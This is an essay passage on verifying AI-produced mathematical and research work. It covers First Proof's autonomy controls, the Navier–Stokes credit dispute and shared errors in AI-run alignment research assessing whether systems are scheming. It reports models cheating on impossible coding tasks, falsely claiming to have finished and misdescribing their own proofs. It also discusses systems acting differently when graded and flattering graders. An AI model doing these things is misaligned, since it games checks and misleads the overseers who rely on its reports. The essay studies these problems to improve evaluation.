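People outside the big companies did much worse in that round. According to Scientific American, the best public models had proved two of the ten problems in the organizers' trials, and outside teams that built networks of models added one more. OpenAI and Google together solved about eight. The companies may have had better models or harnesses, or mathematicians may have contributed ideas that nobody disclosed. Google said its method involved "absolutely no human intervention", but readers could not confirm that from the proofs alone.

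Abouzaid and colleagues describe the autonomy of the AI systems as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. In the second round, First Proof started a fresh cloud server for each system, copied over the code and problems, and restricted incoming connections to its own operator. The systems could still call models and fetch papers. First Proof then published the logs and harness code, and did so again in the third round.

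The remaining doubt is probably about the models themselves, which mostly ran on their developers' servers, outside First Proof's control. The models were public, which helps because anyone with enough money can repeat the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat it with the February model, which kept changing during the week.

Running every system is too expensive for a public experiment. When First Proof planned one for June, it asked participants to submit a complete transcript of their exchanges with the models and a record of the computing resources they used. But participants decide what goes into the transcript, so someone who worked on a problem in six sessions could submit only the last.

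### Copied ideas and missing citations

Some second-round answers to the Möbius band problem reused Schwartz's terms and labels, which showed that they drew on his work. A whole set of matching labels could hardly be a coincidence, though a single shared letter could be.

For Problem 1, about the symmetries of infinite structures, it was less clear whether the systems knew of earlier work. Referees noticed that the answers from the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro resembled published work by Turetsky, and that the title of one of Turetsky's papers shared keywords with the problem. They thought it reasonably likely that the systems knew this work but couldn't check, so they began their complaint with "if the AI system was aware of" it.

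The systems should have cited Turetsky even if they reached the same idea on their own, because scholars have to credit earlier work. A referee who knows the literature can therefore grade attribution from the text. Referees found missing or wrong citations in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers. But the text may not show where the system got an idea.

Copying is easier to detect than to rule out. Suppose half of the answers to a problem copy a published argument, and half of those copies keep wording that reveals the source. An answer without such wording still has a one-in-three chance of being a copy (0.25 ÷ 0.75). If a harness rewrites its answers so that only one copy in twenty keeps the wording, that chance rises to 49 percent, barely below the 50 percent chance before the wording was checked.

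Logs help if they list the papers a system opened. If Turetsky's paper had been on the list, the referees would have had good reason to think the system used it. Its absence would prove little, because the model might have learned the argument in training. Checking that would require searching the training data, which AI companies rarely release.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. Their proof, which passed a check in Lean, shows that under the equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite in finite time. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that OpenAI said a customer would pay $15 million for a similar effort.

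Two mathematicians had been working on closely related problems for about a year. Tristan Buckmaster teaches at New York University, and Levent Alpöge works for Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and their approach built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, on August 15 they obtained a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction.

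Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his and Alpöge's progress and then adopted their method, which almost nobody else he knew was pursuing. The two had put all their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»*, a Russian news report in The Insider, adds that Buckmaster does not accuse OpenAI of theft and does not know whether it used his data.

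OpenAI denies that the pair's work influenced its proof, but acknowledges that it began on September 1 after hearing a rumor it later connected with the two mathematicians. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that it offered to announce the results jointly and recognize their priority. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The company's Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to the pair's.

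OpenAI's position on training became firmer within days. It first wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company then told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but leave out most of the year-long project, so the stronger denial doesn't cover the earlier drafts.

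The finished proof could have come about in at least three ways. The agents may have developed the method from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Some knowledge of the pair's approach may have reached OpenAI's staff along with the rumor. Or the model may have learned something from the drafts in training. OpenAI maintains that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work. Lean would accept the proof in all three cases, so its correctness doesn't show which one happened. The similarity between the methods is only weak evidence that the pair's work reached OpenAI, because both groups could have read the same papers.

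Dated prompts would show what the staff told the agents at the start, and training records could show whether the model was trained on the drafts. OpenAI holds both, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation. It would be harder to judge how much the rumor influenced the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had heard that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, which prompted them to try their new model on the others. News that a famous problem has been solved can make it seem worth spending millions of dollars on the next one, even if nobody reveals a method.

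An earlier dispute shows why a system's training data and what it can access while working need separate answers. The mathematician Andreas Thom and a colleague had spent months talking with ChatGPT about a problem on matchings in networks. After OpenAI produced a proof in the area, Thom asked whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. Notebookcheck reports that Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct access, not training.

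In August, OpenAI wrote that attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced", according to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*. Readers can't apply that standard to a proof without knowing its history. This is also true of human work done with AI help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the pair's November proof, which needs no outside force, "heavily AI-assisted", but readers can't tell from that phrase which ideas came from the mathematicians.

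### Whether anyone understands the answer

Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter three days after OpenAI's announcement. They criticized AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of mathematical understanding.

Software can now certify a proof before people understand it. Tom's Hardware reports that Buckmaster called the AI-written proof of his and Alpöge's August result "the most horrendous" he had seen and planned to rewrite it. The two still verified it in Lean a week after the breakthrough.

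An AI system can also misdescribe its own proof. A referee for ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 in June found all the technical details correct, but called a summary of the strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The answer passed because the proof did not depend on the summary. If a human had written that summary, the referee might reasonably have asked whether the author understood the proof.

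STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

A video provides some evidence that the paper can't, but an author could read out an explanation written by an AI system. Live questions would be a better test but would take more of the experts' time. The nearest equivalent for the AI system is to give it variants of the problem and see whether it can adapt its argument.

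### When approved answers share an error

The stakes are higher when people rely on a large body of AI research than when they grade one proof. Carlsmith discusses this for *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, as do Bowkis and colleagues.

Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could safely do this research as well as the best human experts. If people can't tell good work from bad, they will struggle to train a system to do good work. They may instead get one that flatters their opinions or cheats on the test. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, where graders can rely only on their own judgment and have less reason to trust an AI system's honesty than a colleague's.

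Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research could mislead people even if no system tried to deceive them. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next one is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The assessment combines many studies into a single probability. Some studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. Even if every study is sound, whoever combines them may treat them as more independent than they are.

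Reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research for several reasons. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also write so many papers that reviewers have to hurry.

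Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about harder tasks, where nobody has a simple test to run.

Their example of a bad combination is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

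Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50 percent belief that a system is scheming. Each paper always reassures the assessor about a safe system, and mistakenly does so about a scheming one 20 percent of the time. If e is the chance that all n papers are reassuring about a scheming system, then after n reassuring papers

P(scheming) = e ÷ (1 + e).

With independent errors, e = 0.2ⁿ. Now suppose a shared assumption has a 5 percent chance of failing, and its failure makes every paper wrong about a scheming system. To keep each paper's total error rate at 20 percent, its chance of being wrong when the assumption holds must be 15.8 percent, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20. Then e = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ. The last column covers papers that are always right or wrong together.

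| Reassuring papers | Independent errors | 5% risk of a shared error | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

After ten papers, an assessor who wrongly assumes independence would put the risk at about 1 in 10 million when it is 1 in 21. Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal the mistake, because each has the same 20 percent error rate in every column. More papers of the same kind would not help either, since the risk barely changes after the fifth. One more paper with the same error rate that doesn't depend on the shared assumption would lower the risk to about 1 percent.

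Comparing papers in pairs can also miss a connection between their errors, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Suppose three papers have four equally likely patterns of error: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were unrelated, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as unrelated errors would produce.

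How often AI research shares errors is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument about it but do not measure it. Some indirect evidence suggests the problem is real. In the study of health questions described earlier, three language models repeated a grading model's mistakes twice as often as would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers also tended to drift toward the same few methods.

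### Whether experiments can correct the errors

Human researchers share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how a field can recover by testing its ideas. They doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

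Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work, a large part of the field, where more data can usually correct a bad judgment. AI companies also have commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI research in fields such as biology, and some of those methods should carry over. The AI systems in Carlsmith's plan only have to match the best human researchers, so graders wouldn't have to judge work far beyond human ability.

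Carlsmith then proposes using automated experiments to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. Good results would be some evidence that it can also handle difficulty 3, where nobody can grade the answers.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that a system might instead learn to write answers that look good to people. It would do well at the first two levels, where graders can recognize a good answer, and fail at the third without anyone noticing. Another reader raised the problem of omissions. People can usually confirm a model's finding that a paper lacks an important idea, but they can't confirm a finding that nothing is missing.

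These objections weaken the case for conceptual research more than the case for experiments. Carlsmith accepts that even a safety assessment built on experiments needs some conceptual judgment, because someone has to decide what the results imply together. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious mistakes at this step. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much good experiments on today's systems can make up for weak judgment about future ones.

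Independent human solutions could help test that judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, and comparing the agents' conclusions with the human results. This would show how well agents weigh conflicting evidence on problems with known answers. It can't cover questions people haven't answered yet, which may be hard in ways the solved ones aren't.

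### Expecting a grade, and what logs leave out

An AI system might also perform differently when it expects to be graded. It might take more care or avoid its usual shortcuts, in which case the graded answers would overstate the quality of its ordinary work. Evaluators can make a test resemble normal use, but it is hard to be sure the system hasn't noticed the difference.

A reasoning log may show that a system suspected it was being tested, borrowed an argument or knew about a gap that it didn't mention in the final answer. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that mattered, so a log without such passages is only weak reassurance.

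Software faults can also make logs misleading. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a harness in which models from three companies review each proof. In one run, the Gemini and GPT reviewers rejected, on mathematical grounds, a proof that was wrongly presented as settling a problem. The call to the Claude reviewer failed with a technical error. The harness recorded all three results as "approved: false", which looks like a unanimous rejection.

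Treating a failed call as a rejection is sensible when the aim is to keep wrong proofs out. But it made the record of the reviewers' verdicts wrong, and the developers could tell only because they had also kept a detailed trace of the run. Recording "no verdict" separately would have prevented the confusion.
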